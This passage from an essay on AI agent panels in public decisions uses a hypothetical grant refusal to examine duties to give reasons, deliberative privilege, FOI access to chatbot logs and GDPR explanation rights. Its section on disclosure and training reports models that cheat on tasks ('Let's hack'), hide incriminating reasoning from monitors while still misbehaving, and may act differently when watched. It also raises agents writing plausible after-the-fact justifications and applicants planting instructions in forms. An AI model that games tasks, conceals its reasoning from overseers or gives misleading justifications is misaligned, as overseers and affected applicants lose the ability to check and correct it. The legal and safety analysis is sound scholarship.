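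The chair wrote its summary and the letter after the vote. A court would not object to that alone, because the council acts when it sends the letter, and the letter contains the reasons. If Ms A appealed and the council then replied that her application had also been late, it would be doing what Nielsen did. The legal rule is about timing, which works fairly well for human officials because they have to commit to their reasons before they know what the challenge will be. A language model can write a defence against every likely objection in the seconds between the vote and the letter. That defence would be early enough to satisfy *Chenery* even if none of it had influenced any assessor.

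The letter attributes the refusal to "careful consideration by the assessment panel", which shifts responsibility away from the council. In the DACA case, the White House insisted that the law left it only two real options, a sudden cancellation by a judge or an orderly end to the programme. The council's wording similarly suggests that the panel reached a view and the council merely passed it on. But the council chose the panel, accepted a system that counts votes on the outcome and not on each condition, and left the assessors to disagree about what income means. Ms A would most want to challenge these decisions, and no one at the council takes responsibility for them in the letter.

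Pretext is harder to establish. In the letter, the council tells Ms A that she does not meet the conditions, although most of the panel thought she met each of them. Suppose the council sent a better letter that cited only her income. That ground persuaded one assessor, so it contributed to the decision, and under the census judgment a court would probably accept it as one of several reasons. A letter that cited missing bank statements, which no assessor had mentioned, would be pretextual. Ms A could not tell from the letters alone which one was pretextual. She would need the transcript, or at least each assessor's findings.

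### Officials who don't know the reason

In the cases so far, the officials knew why they had acted, even when they hid it. Cofone's essay for the legal blog Balkinization, *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, describes a case in which they did not know. For much of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. Certain characteristics, such as dual nationality, raised a family's risk score. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims with no information about why the score was high. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

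Parents could find out that their payments had stopped and how much the authority wanted back, but not that they had been singled out because of a score or what had raised it. The official handling the claim could not have told them. Often parents could not find out what was supposed to be wrong with their paperwork either, which the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised in 2017 after examining the treatment of 232 families. Suspicion of those families had begun with an investigation of their childminding agency, so the algorithm was not the only reason parents were left without an explanation. When parents later obtained their files, officials had blacked out many of the pages.

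Cofone concludes that AI does not relieve courts and agencies of the duty to defend the reasoning behind their decisions, though it can make the duty harder to fulfil. Ms A's council has a different difficulty from the Dutch officials, who had a number with no reasons attached. Her panel produced pages of reasons, but the council received one paragraph.

Pasquale (2025) argues in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* that more text would not solve the problem, because in many cases a human should do the reasoning. He discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google AI service draft rulings on unemployment appeals, which would cut the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review and sign every ruling. Pasquale worries that referees under pressure will approve whatever sounds plausible. He also reports experts' warning that a court might be unable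 to correct the result, because Nevada's courts cannot substitute their own judgement for the referee's.

Pasquale finds a better model in *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed bridge near land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred. A statute required the minister to consider the representations people had made, but he relied on a summary of some of them. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to the material, because someone who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view". By that standard, a council officer would not have considered Ms A's application if they approved its refusal after reading only the chair's paragraph. Pasquale adds that British and Australian courts can also set aside a decision if an official relied so heavily on technology that they never exercised their own discretion. He accepts automation for simple, low-stakes matters,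 such as fishing licences, if applicants can appeal to a person.

One reply, which *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* calls the "universal inscrutability argument", is that human brains are as opaque as language models, so machine decisions should have to meet only the standard of explanation that the law already sets. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast about AI and judging, Frazier and Cox (2026) discuss the related point that judges also struggle to explain themselves when they are unsure what they ought to do. The comparison is fair as far as it concerns mechanisms, but it doesn't answer Pasquale's concern about responsibility, because Ms A's adviser can ask an officer why back pay counted this time and remind the officer of the answer when the next applicant has the same problem.

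### Whether a model's own reasoning could satisfy the duty

In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping considers whether the reasoning a language model writes out as it works could serve as the contemporaneous grounds that *Chenery* requires. A government AI tool would need to use the evidence accurately and explain its decisions in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. The explanation would also need "fidelity to the actual reasoning process", since *Chenery* generally rules out later justifications. Ping looks at chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user shows the model a worked example, tells it to think step by step, or has it solve the easier parts of a problem first.

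Early results on simple arithmetic and logic were encouraging, but Ping lists several problems that later studies found. Models sometimes reason soundly and then depart from that reasoning at the last step. Written steps can also raise a model's confidence in a way that hides the usual signs of an invented fact. People tend to trust automated systems too much, particularly when the answer comes with a plausible explanation. Ping concludes that the method is not ready. The prompting tricks now look dated, because many current models write private reasoning without them. It is still unclear whether written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer, and researchers have tested this directly. In practice, Ms A's council also can't rely on reasoning that the model's developer withholds.

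Ping may be asking for more than judges do. In *Chenery* the Court held the Commission to the grounds it had stated, without asking whether those were the commissioners' real reasons. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect courts to treat AI similarly. If a new regulation comes with evidence, answers to significant comments and a coherent explanation, they doubt that a judge will ask how the agency used AI, unless something suggests that the agency relied on it too much. They think an agency is legally safer if the system proposes several options with their pros and cons and officials choose between them. Their argument is about regulations, which go through public comment. Individual refusals do not, so fewer people are likely to notice a bad one.

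In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude propose that judges vary how closely they scrutinise a decision according to how much room the legislature left for value judgements, whether the AI did substantive work or only tasks such as retrieving documents, and whether the decision affects people's rights or safety. They describe AI as predicting the next word, which oversimplifies models trained to reason at length, but their proposal does not depend on that description. All three considerations favour close scrutiny of Ms A's refusal, because whether hardship was "unavoidable" is a value judgement, the agents made the decision themselves, and she could lose her home.

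### What Ms A could obtain

The council might need only a two-paragraph letter to meet the duty. It would have to tell Ms A which condition she had failed and what facts it had relied on, and answer the best point in her favour, that the wages were months overdue.

The council would find those paragraphs hard to write honestly, because each condition had majority support, so there is no failed condition to report. An officer who tried to name one would have to ask the supplier for the assessors' findings and would then discover how the chair had counted the votes. The duty to give reasons might expose the error before Ms A read the letter, if a person wrote the letter and checked it against the record. But a chair agent told to produce an adequate letter could pick the income ground and write two fluent paragraphs about it.

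The duty to give reasons would not normally entitle Ms A to the transcript, the votes or the private reasoning. American, European and English judges all require reasons that let a person decide whether to bring a challenge and let a court review the decision, but they generally keep the discussion behind those reasons confidential. The census case shows that a court can examine internal papers when it sees strong signs of bad faith, but Ms A would have only the letter in which to find them.

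## Why human deliberations are kept confidential, and whether the grounds hold for machines

American judges usually refuse to ask how an official arrived at a decision. The U.S. Supreme Court took this position firmly in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a dispute over the lower maximum rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for livestock brokers at the Kansas City stockyards. At the trial, the brokers questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record, which ran to 1,340 printed pages plus exhibits, and about his talks with subordinates. They also stressed a memorandum in which one of his officials had raised points in their favour.

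The Court held that the Secretary should never have had to answer questions. Justice Frankfurter wrote that examining a judge in this way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility", and that courts owed administrators the same respect.

Thirty years later, the Court set limits on this rule in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved money for a six-lane motorway through a Memphis park without making formal findings, although Congress had forbidden this if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Court said that if officials make findings at the time of a decision, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning those officials. If there are no findings, questioning the officials may be the only way to review the decision.

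The bad-faith exception was the one that mattered in the census case, but the point about missing findings may be more useful to Ms A, because her letter contains none. A court that followed *Overton Park* could examine how the decision was made without suspecting anyone of dishonesty. The council could try to avoid this by writing findings afterwards, as the Supreme Court allowed the Secretary to do, but the Court also told judges to read such findings critically.

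Under US freedom-of-information law, the deliberative process privilege allows a federal agency to withhold internal documents that staff wrote while discussing a decision that had not yet been made. In *Coastal States Gas Corp. v. Department of Energy* (1980), a federal appeals court gave three grounds for the privilege. Junior staff should be able to give frank opinions without fear of public ridicule, agencies should not have to reveal proposals too early, and the public should not mistake a reason somebody suggested for the reason the agency acted on. Lauren Harper, who holds a chair on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, points out that the privilege is discretionary, so an agency may still release the documents.

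Juries have stronger protection. After a verdict, American courts generally refuse to hear a juror's account of what the jurors said to one another. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017) explains that this rule keeps verdicts final and assures jurors that nobody will use their remarks to reopen the case. The summary of the judgment on FindLaw adds that the rule encourages vigorous discussion and protects jurors from harassment.

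*Peña-Rodriguez* created an exception for racial bias. After a jury convicted a man of harassment and unlawful sexual contact, two jurors told his lawyer that a third had expressed anti-Hispanic bias against the defendant and his alibi witness (UNC School of Government, 2017). The Court held that judges must be able to consider such evidence if a juror clearly stated that he relied on racial stereotypes or animus to convict. In a dissent quoted by The New York Times, Justice Alito replied that the Constitution promises an impartial jury and gives no reason to treat racial bias differently from other kinds of juror misconduct.

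### Whether the grounds apply to agents

Human deliberations are kept confidential to encourage candour, protect participants from pressure, preserve finality and keep people from confusing discarded views with the decision. People cite candour most often, but it has the least force for a panel of agents. An official may keep quiet about a doubt because a newspaper could print it or a superior remember it, whereas an assessor agent has no promotion to lose and normally no memory of earlier cases.

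The people who write the prompts do have reputations. A council officer who wanted to tell the assessors to be strict with applicants who had left their jobs might phrase the instruction more carefully, or leave it out, if applicants could read it. But an instruction that governs every application works as a rule, and the privilege was never meant to keep rules secret. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court distinguished advice given before a decision, which an agency may withhold, from documents that explain a decision already made or state the policy the agency applies. The votes in Ms A's case are also hard to describe as advice, because they decided the case and the chair only counted them.

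American judges have begun to consider whether a person's conversations with a chatbot can be privileged. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant tried to keep his exchanges with Claude out of his trial. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* reports that Judge Rakoff refused, partly because privilege requires a "trusting human relationship" and a person cannot have one with an AI tool. Mondaq reports that in *Warner*, a court held that a litigant had not given up the protection for her trial preparation by using a chatbot, because chatbots are "tools, not persons". Both courts were deciding what to protect for the sake of the human user, but a panel's transcript has no such user, except where it repeats what an officer wrote.

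Protection from pressure is also a much weaker reason for confidentiality here, because nobody can threaten an assessor agent. Councillors or landlords can put pressure on the officers who configure it, but secrecy would make that harder to detect. An applicant can try to influence the agents through the text of an application, but that problem belongs with the objection about gaming.

Finality is different because it doesn't depend on the feelings of whoever deliberated. Councils need to close cases, and a long transcript will nearly always contain some mistake that a disappointed applicant could use to challenge the decision. Courts limit such challenges in human cases through measures such as appeal deadlines and a requirement that the error could have affected the result. Ms A's council could adopt both. Reopening a case would also be less of a burden for the council than for a criminal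 court, since no witness has to testify again and a council officer could decide her application in an afternoon.

The worry about confusion may be stronger for machines than for people. A reader of the private reasoning could easily mistake an idea the model discarded for the basis for the decision. Even in the transcript, an agent's first opinion may differ from its final vote. The council could reduce this risk by marking which findings each assessor still held when it voted. In Ms A's case, this would show that no single ground for refusal had a majority, so the decision itself was confused.

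*Peña-Rodriguez* also suggests a reason to give a panel less secrecy than a jury. The bias in that case came to light because two jurors were troubled enough to tell a lawyer. Agents on a panel wouldn't report bias afterwards, so if an assessor wrote something prejudiced about Ms A's surname, the transcript might be the only evidence. The exception requires a clear statement of bias, though, and an assessor could mark her down for her surname without writing one. A replay test with a different surname would be a better way to look for such bias.

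### When disclosure affects training

A stronger version of the candour argument applies even to agents without feelings or careers. If developers train a model to write reasoning that readers find acceptable, the written reasoning may stop reflecting what the model does.

OpenAI gave a form of this argument in September 2024, when it announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* explained that the company might want to monitor the hidden reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its user. OpenAI said this would work only if the model was free to express its thoughts unaltered, so it would not train the reasoning to follow company policy or please users. But it did not want users to see reasoning that lacked this training, so it decided to hide the raw text. Its other reasons included user experience and competitive advantage.

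*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains the mechanism in more detail. Developers usually train a reasoning model by rewarding its final answer, not its reasoning steps. Training changes the private reasoning only in ways that help the model reach rewarded answers, so the reasoning can contain things that developers would penalise in the answer. For example, models that were cheating on a task have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. If developers start to reward reasoning for its style or inoffensiveness, it may become a less accurate guide to how the model reaches its answers.

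The pressure can also be indirect. If raters can see a model's reasoning, it may affect how they rate its answers, and those ratings then shape later training. Korbak and colleagues warn that showing the reasoning to users could backfire, because developers would want it to "look safe" and to avoid legal and reputational trouble. They make no recommendation either way. Experiments before and since have generally supported the concern about training, showing that models penalised for incriminating reasoning can learn to leave it out while continuing to misbehave.

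It doesn't follow that Ms A should be refused the record. By the time she reads it, the panel has finished, and her reaction changes the model only if someone uses it in training or in choosing what to train next. A developer might collect complaints about embarrassing reasoning and train the model to avoid it. A supplier might replace its model with one whose records attracted fewer appeals, even if the new model decided cases no better. And if applicants posted their records online, later models might learn from them what a record is supposed to look like.

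Some of these routes are easy to close. The council's contract could forbid the supplier and the developer from training on disclosed records or on applicants' complaints about them. It is harder to stop a developer from making its models' reasoning blander out of fear of lawsuits. One applicant reading one record creates very little of that fear, but a legal right for every applicant in the country to read raw private reasoning could create a lot. Having a reviewer read the reasoning in confidence would create less fear than publishing it, but some pressure would remain because the reviewer's adverse findings could also embarrass the developer.

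This argument is much weaker against disclosing the transcript. The messages the agents send one another are outputs, and developers already train outputs to look helpful and harmless. Korbak and colleagues make the same point about older models that reason only when prompted, whose written steps face the same pressures as their other outputs. Showing Ms A the transcript therefore puts little at risk that training has not already affected, but because of that training she should not read it as a frank account.

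Models might behave differently if a prompt tells them that the applicant will read the discussion. Korbak and colleagues raise a similar possibility for private reasoning, and want researchers to test whether models hide malicious reasoning when they have information that someone is monitoring it. The council could test its own panel, as nobody could test a jury, by running a few hundred old applications with and without the notice and comparing the votes. If only the tone changed, disclosure would have done the panel little harm. If the notice made the assessors more generous or more cautious, the council would have to decide which version of the panel applied its scheme correctly.

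### Officials' chatbot logs

Journalists have already obtained officials' conversations with chatbots, which resemble a panel's transcript. It is hard to decide whether such records should be disclosed because a person writes half of each conversation, and the usual grounds for secrecy apply to that half.

In March 2025, *New Scientist* obtained some of the ChatGPT exchanges of Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized businesses had been slow to take up AI (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals*). The government first refused the request, saying it would include personal conversations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025). The release surprised people partly because ministers' search histories had stayed private. The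 reason for the difference, according to The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*, is that a search does not produce new information.

The disclosure frustrated some ministers. Savage (2025), in *The net widens Disclosure increases scope of FoI requests*, recalls Tony Blair's complaint that freedom of information risked stopping frank discussion. The complaint has some force here, because a minister who expects a magazine to publish his chatbot questions may stop asking basic ones, which are a sensible use of a chatbot.

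In Washington State, the broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, found that most of the logs were mundane, such as requests to fix a spreadsheet or soften an email. Some involved residents directly. When an older man in Bellingham wrote that he could not afford his utilities, an official pasted his email into ChatGPT and asked for "a sympathetic response". The reply he received included the line "I hear your frustration" and gave no indication of how the official had produced it.

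The logs also contained evidence of possible wrongdoing. In one, a Bellingham employee asked ChatGPT to help steer a large contract to a preferred supplier. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that the city opened an independent investigation. The preferred company's bid was $1 million higher than its rival's, according to My Bellingham Now. The employee had used the chatbot to draft the application requirements. A losing bidder who saw only the finished requirements would have had little reason to suspect that someone had written them to favour a competitor.

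The employees in these cases wrote candidly, perhaps because they did not expect anyone to read the logs, so future logs may be less revealing. Some logs end with the user asking how to export a ChatGPT history, probably after hearing of the journalists' request. Bellingham's mayor told Sanford that the city had no record of her chats because she had not been logged in. She considered that work "transitory" and said she now makes sure she is logged in. A panel's supplier could also delete the transcript soon after the vote, so a right of access would achieve little without a duty to keep the record.

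US law is still unsettled on whether officials must release their conversations with AI. Steve Zansberg, a media lawyer, wrote in September that no court had published a decision on the question (*Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws*, Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, 2026). Texas's transport department had released many of these conversations, while Colorado Springs had refused to release its mayor's, relying partly on the state's version of the deliberative process privilege. The federal housing department also used the privilege to withhold over 100 documents about its use of AI to pick out regulations to change or eliminate. Harper reports that the department extended the privilege to prompts and to what it called "deliberative AI input".

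Some cities still release chatbot logs. In November 2026, Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) described the logs of a city manager in Kingsland, Georgia, who had used ChatGPT to write laws and policies for about 20,000 people. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports that, after the city passed an ordinance on data centres without a public hearing, he asked ChatGPT to reword a message so that it would not sound "like we broke the law". A court looking for bad faith would want this kind of evidence, which was in the prompt, not in the output.

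Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, states in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that freedom of information law covers both the prompts and the output when a public authority's staff use AI for work. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority has to search it. The authority may rely on the ordinary exemptions, but it can't withhold an output just because the output is wrong.

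Ms A has a better claim than the journalists in one respect, because she wants the record of a decision about herself. The candour objection to her request is also weaker, since the discussion contains no official's passing thoughts. The journalists' cases still help her, because if public bodies can release the human half of a conversation without serious harm, it is hard to see why they should withhold a conversation between agents on the ground that it was deliberative.

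### Copying, privacy, gaming and expense

A developer may object that disclosure would let rivals copy its model. That would be a reason to limit bulk release of raw private reasoning, but it is a weak reason to refuse Ms A her own transcript. Rivals could copy the model through distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a better one. Full reasoning is especially useful for this because it contains the intermediate steps. But distillation needs a large number of examples, and a few pages about one hardship grant would contribute almost nothing. A rival could get far more by paying for the service and asking it questions. The risk grows if someone pools the records. Sanford explains in Cascade PBS's *Stories on city employees’ AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide* that researchers at Stanford plan hundreds of requests to build a collection of government chat logs.

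The supplier has a better case for protecting its prompts, which may be most of what it sells. A reviewer could read them in confidence and tell Ms A about any instruction that affected her. Courts differ, though, in how they weigh trade secrets against a person's need to know.

The record may also contain personal data about other people. Ms A's mentions her father's care and her former employer's late payment, but she supplied those facts herself. The problem is harder in a scheme with a fixed budget, where assessors may compare applicants, so that one person's record describes the others' misfortunes. Such details turned up in unexpected places in the Washington logs, including requests for help with managing an employee with ADHD and with writing to someone whose relative was ill.

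The usual answer is to black out the sensitive parts, but this can hide too much. The Dutch parents received files with many unreadable pages. Someone independent of the council should be able to compare the redacted version with the original. Where the assessors ranked applicants, the council could give Ms A the findings about her and anonymous descriptions of the cases ranked just above and below hers.

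Gaming is a more serious objection for some systems than for others. If Ms A's record showed that assessors accept that leaving work was unavoidable when an applicant has a doctor's letter, future applicants would send doctors' letters. That isn't a problem if the letters are true. A council should want applicants to know what evidence its scheme requires, and if only experienced advisers know, their clients get an unfair advantage. False claims would be a problem, but the council can check those against bank statements and other documents whether or not the record is public.

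The objection is much stronger for a system that looks for fraud, because someone who knows which patterns trigger an inquiry can avoid them. Language models are also vulnerable to applicants who write instructions into their forms, and detailed knowledge of the prompts would make it easier to write instructions that work. The council could reasonably keep its fraud indicators and security instructions from applicants while letting an independent reviewer see them. Withholding the assessors' findings about Ms A would be harder to justify on this ground, because they concern the scheme's rules and facts she already knows.

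Finally, disclosure costs money. *Asking for more* (Rosenbaum, 2026) reports that UK central government departments received 46,545 freedom-of-information requests in 2025, 21 per cent more than the year before. Rosenbaum thinks AI use is one cause. Practitioners have told the Information Commissioner's Office that requests made with AI can be very long and repetitive. British authorities may refuse a request that would cost too much or is excessively burdensome, but if it is over the cost limit, they must first help the requester narrow it.

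Most of these requests require officials to search for something. Ms A's record could be much easier to provide if the software filed each case's votes and findings together, because an officer could then send them with the refusal letter. The transcript would take longer, since someone would have to check it for other people's data, so the council might supply it only on request. Private reasoning would take the most work to check because there is so much of it, and the developer would first have to agree to release it. The council has the most bargaining power over these arrangements before it signs the contract.

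## Rights to an explanation under the GDPR and other European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers private bodies as well as public ones, unlike the duty to give reasons in administrative law. Its duties fall mainly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data. If Ms A's council is in an EU country, it is the controller, and the software supplier is probably a "processor", which handles her data on the council's behalf. She can therefore send her request to the council even though the supplier holds most of the record. The GDPR requires their contract to make the supplier help with such requests where possible, so never having received the transcript is a poor excuse for the council.

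### The dispute over "meaningful information"

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

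Articles 13 and 14 list what an organisation must tell people when it obtains their data, and Article 15 lets them ask for information later. For automated decisions, all three use the same wording to require "meaningful information about the logic involved" and information about the significance and likely consequences for the person. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which says that safeguards should include a right to an explanation of the decision reached. Courts use recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, to interpret the articles, but recitals do not create duties on their own.

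Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued from this wording in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They separated an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. Organisations give the notices under Articles 13 and 14 before they decide anything, so those notices can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same words, so they thought it should have the same meaning. Legislators had also considered putting a right to an explanation in the binding text but left it in the recital.

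Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that anyone could separate the system from the decision so neatly, because someone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can often work out why it produced a particular result. The second point is weaker for a panel of language models, which can reach different results when given the same application twice.

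The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since settled much of the dispute in two cases about credit scores.

### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan. A woman known as OQ asked it for her data after a lender turned her down. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

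In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ, the loan applicant, could not have obtained an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have had to explain its logic because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

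The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains. The prohibition may matter more to Ms A than any explanation. She has no contract with the council, and her consent would hardly be free when she needed the grant to pay her rent. The council would therefore need a law that authorises automated refusals and protects applicants. Without such a law, the refusal is unlawful however well the council explains it.

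### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found this too little for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing further, and Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce the judgment because they thought the company had already done enough.

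CK challenged their refusal in another court, which asked an expert what the company should hand over. The expert's list included the data about her that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had good reason to want a check, because the score that the company reported to CK indicated very good credit, while the assessment used to turn her down had found that she might not be able to pay €10 a month.

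The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism of automated decision-making and its result. The judges reasoned mainly from the purpose of Article 15, much as Selbst and Powles had. In their view, a person can't make proper use of the right to contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it. They also drew on Recital 71, although it is not binding.

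The explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a way that lets them understand which data the system used. It must also be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The company could not use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse.

On this reasoning, the council could not satisfy Ms A's right to an explanation by sending her forty pages of transcript and leaving her to find where the assessors disagreed. But the judgment does not allow the council to withhold the transcript on the ground that it is hard to read. The CJEU was deciding what an adequate explanation requires, and Article 15 gives people a separate right to their own data.

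The judges suggested that the Vienna court might find it a sufficient explanation to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The suggestion concerned credit profiles of that kind, and a national court may decide that another case needs more. Ms A could learn from such a statement that the timing of her back pay mattered, but not that two of the three assessors thought it should never have counted.

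The most demanding part of the ruling addressed the contradiction between CK's good score and the phone company's decision to refuse her. If Dun & Bradstreet had never sent her the profile it produced for the phone company, she was entitled to see it. If that profile differed from the result Dun & Bradstreet had reported to her, the firm also had to explain how it had produced the profile. A clear and plausible account of a different calculation would not be enough. European law therefore comes closer than *Chenery* to requiring faithfulness, meaning that the stated reasons are the real ones.

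It is less clear how CK could find out whether an explanation was faithful. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to check its accuracy, and warned that organisations could otherwise give false information. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It pointed out that she can check whether the personal data behind the decision is correct, but gave her no separate right to test the explanation. CK had reason to be suspicious because the company's two results happened to contradict each other. If it had sent her a poor score with a made-up account of its method, she might never have noticed that the account was false.

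### Who sees the trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule, because a data protection authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. An organisation that claims a secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Secrecy can limit what the person receives, but it should not be a reason to withhold all the information.

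This procedure would suit the prompts in Ms A's case. The supplier could show them to the authority in confidence, and the authority could require the council to tell her about an instruction to treat all back pay as income. Data protection authorities can also demand information from processors directly, so the inquiry could continue even though the council has no copy of the prompts.

The authority would find the private reasoning harder to obtain. It might have to get the text from the model's developer, which may not have kept it and, if based outside the EU, may be beyond the authority's power. The developer might object that rivals could use the text to copy its model, but that objection concerns what Ms A may see and doesn't prevent the authority from looking.

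The main drawback is delay, because a person facing eviction can't wait years for an explanation. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian federal court and the CJEU's judgment, after which the case went back to Vienna.

### Explanations that comply and say little

Suppose the council wrote to Ms A that its system had used her application form and bank statements, and that three AI assessors had considered whether her hardship was unavoidable and whether her income was under the limit, discussed her case and voted to refuse. The letter would be short and readable, and it would identify her data and outline the procedure accurately, but she would still know nothing about the back pay.

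A strict court should reject that letter, because it leaves out the principles the assessors applied and doesn't explain the result. A data protection authority with thousands of complaints might accept it. The ruling requires an explanation to be concise, relevant and true to what happened, but an organisation that wants to say little can emphasise brevity and neglect the other two requirements.

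Other critics doubt that organisations could write a good explanation even if they tried. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR and AI Act*, shares the doubts that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues raised about after-the-fact explanations of complex models. He would allow fully automated decisions only with models simple enough for someone to trace how they produced a result. Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, compared the requirements of several areas of European law with the available explanation techniques and found that the techniques fell short, particularly on whether the explanations were correct.

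Their objection is strongest for the principles an AI panel applied. The only direct evidence of why an assessor treated back pay as income is the text it wrote, which may not reflect what produced its vote. The procedure is much easier to explain, because the supplier's software determines who votes, on what question, and how the chair counts the votes. The council could describe all of that accurately without understanding how a language model works internally.

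That would be enough to show the fault in Ms A's case. The council could tell her that one assessor thought her income was too high, another thought she could have kept her job, and the system counted these as two votes for refusal, even though, for each condition, most assessors thought she met it. This short explanation would give her a better ground for appeal than all of the private reasoning.

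### Which step is the decision in Ms A's case

The panel's vote, the chair's announcement and the letter could each be called the decision. If no person takes part, it matters little which one we choose, because the whole sequence is automated and ends in a refusal that significantly affects her. The chair agent's checking of the other three agents' work is also automated processing.

If a council officer reads the chair's paragraph and approves the refusal, the council might argue that a person took the decision and that Article 22 no longer applies. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, human involvement does not count if it is only a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider the relevant data. An officer who had seen only the vote total and one paragraph would probably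 fail that test.

Ms A can also argue from *SCHUFA* that the panel's vote may itself be the decision if officers nearly always approve what the panel recommends. The council could reply that the case concerned a score that one organisation sold to another, whereas the council is using its own tool. That distinction is fair, but Ms A faces the same gap that worried the CJEU, because the officer who signs the letter doesn't have the assessors' findings and the supplier that has them says it decides nothing.

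The most useful evidence would be how often officers depart from the panel's recommendation and how long they spend on each case. If they read the findings and regularly change the result, the decision is probably theirs. Ms A might then lose her right to an explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, although an official could tell her why back pay counted. She could still argue that she has the right, because Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least" in cases that fall under Article 22.

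### Whether the agents' remarks are her data

Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, whether or not a machine made any decision. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Ms A's bank statements clearly qualify, but it is harder to say whether a remark by an assessor agent does.

In *YS and Others*, the CJEU (2014) had to classify a document that closely resembles a reasoning record. When a Dutch immigration officer drafts a decision on a residence permit, the officer also writes a "minute" that explains the reasons to colleagues. It contains the applicant's details and statements, followed by a legal analysis of a few sentences to several pages. Two of the three applicants had received permits without being given reasons, so the minute was the obvious place to look for them.

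Until July 2009, the Dutch authorities gave applicants the minutes from their own cases on request. The minister ended the practice because the requests took too much work, applicants often misread the analysis, and officers had begun to record less of their discussion. This last reason, the candour objection, would matter little for a panel whose software records every message automatically.

The CJEU held that the applicant's details in the minute were personal data but the legal analysis itself was not. The analysis was at most information about how the authority had applied the law to him. He could not check a legal argument for accuracy the way he could check and correct a date of birth. The judges thought that giving him the analysis would turn data protection into a right of access to official documents, which is a separate area of law. They also accepted that a full and intelligible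 summary of the data could be enough, as the case-tracking site EU Law Radar notes.

Three years later, the CJEU took a broader view of personal data in *Nowak* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant, had failed an examination and wanted to see his script. The court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. Opinions and assessments are personal data if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The comments met this test because they recorded the examiner's opinion of Nowak's performance and could affect his career.

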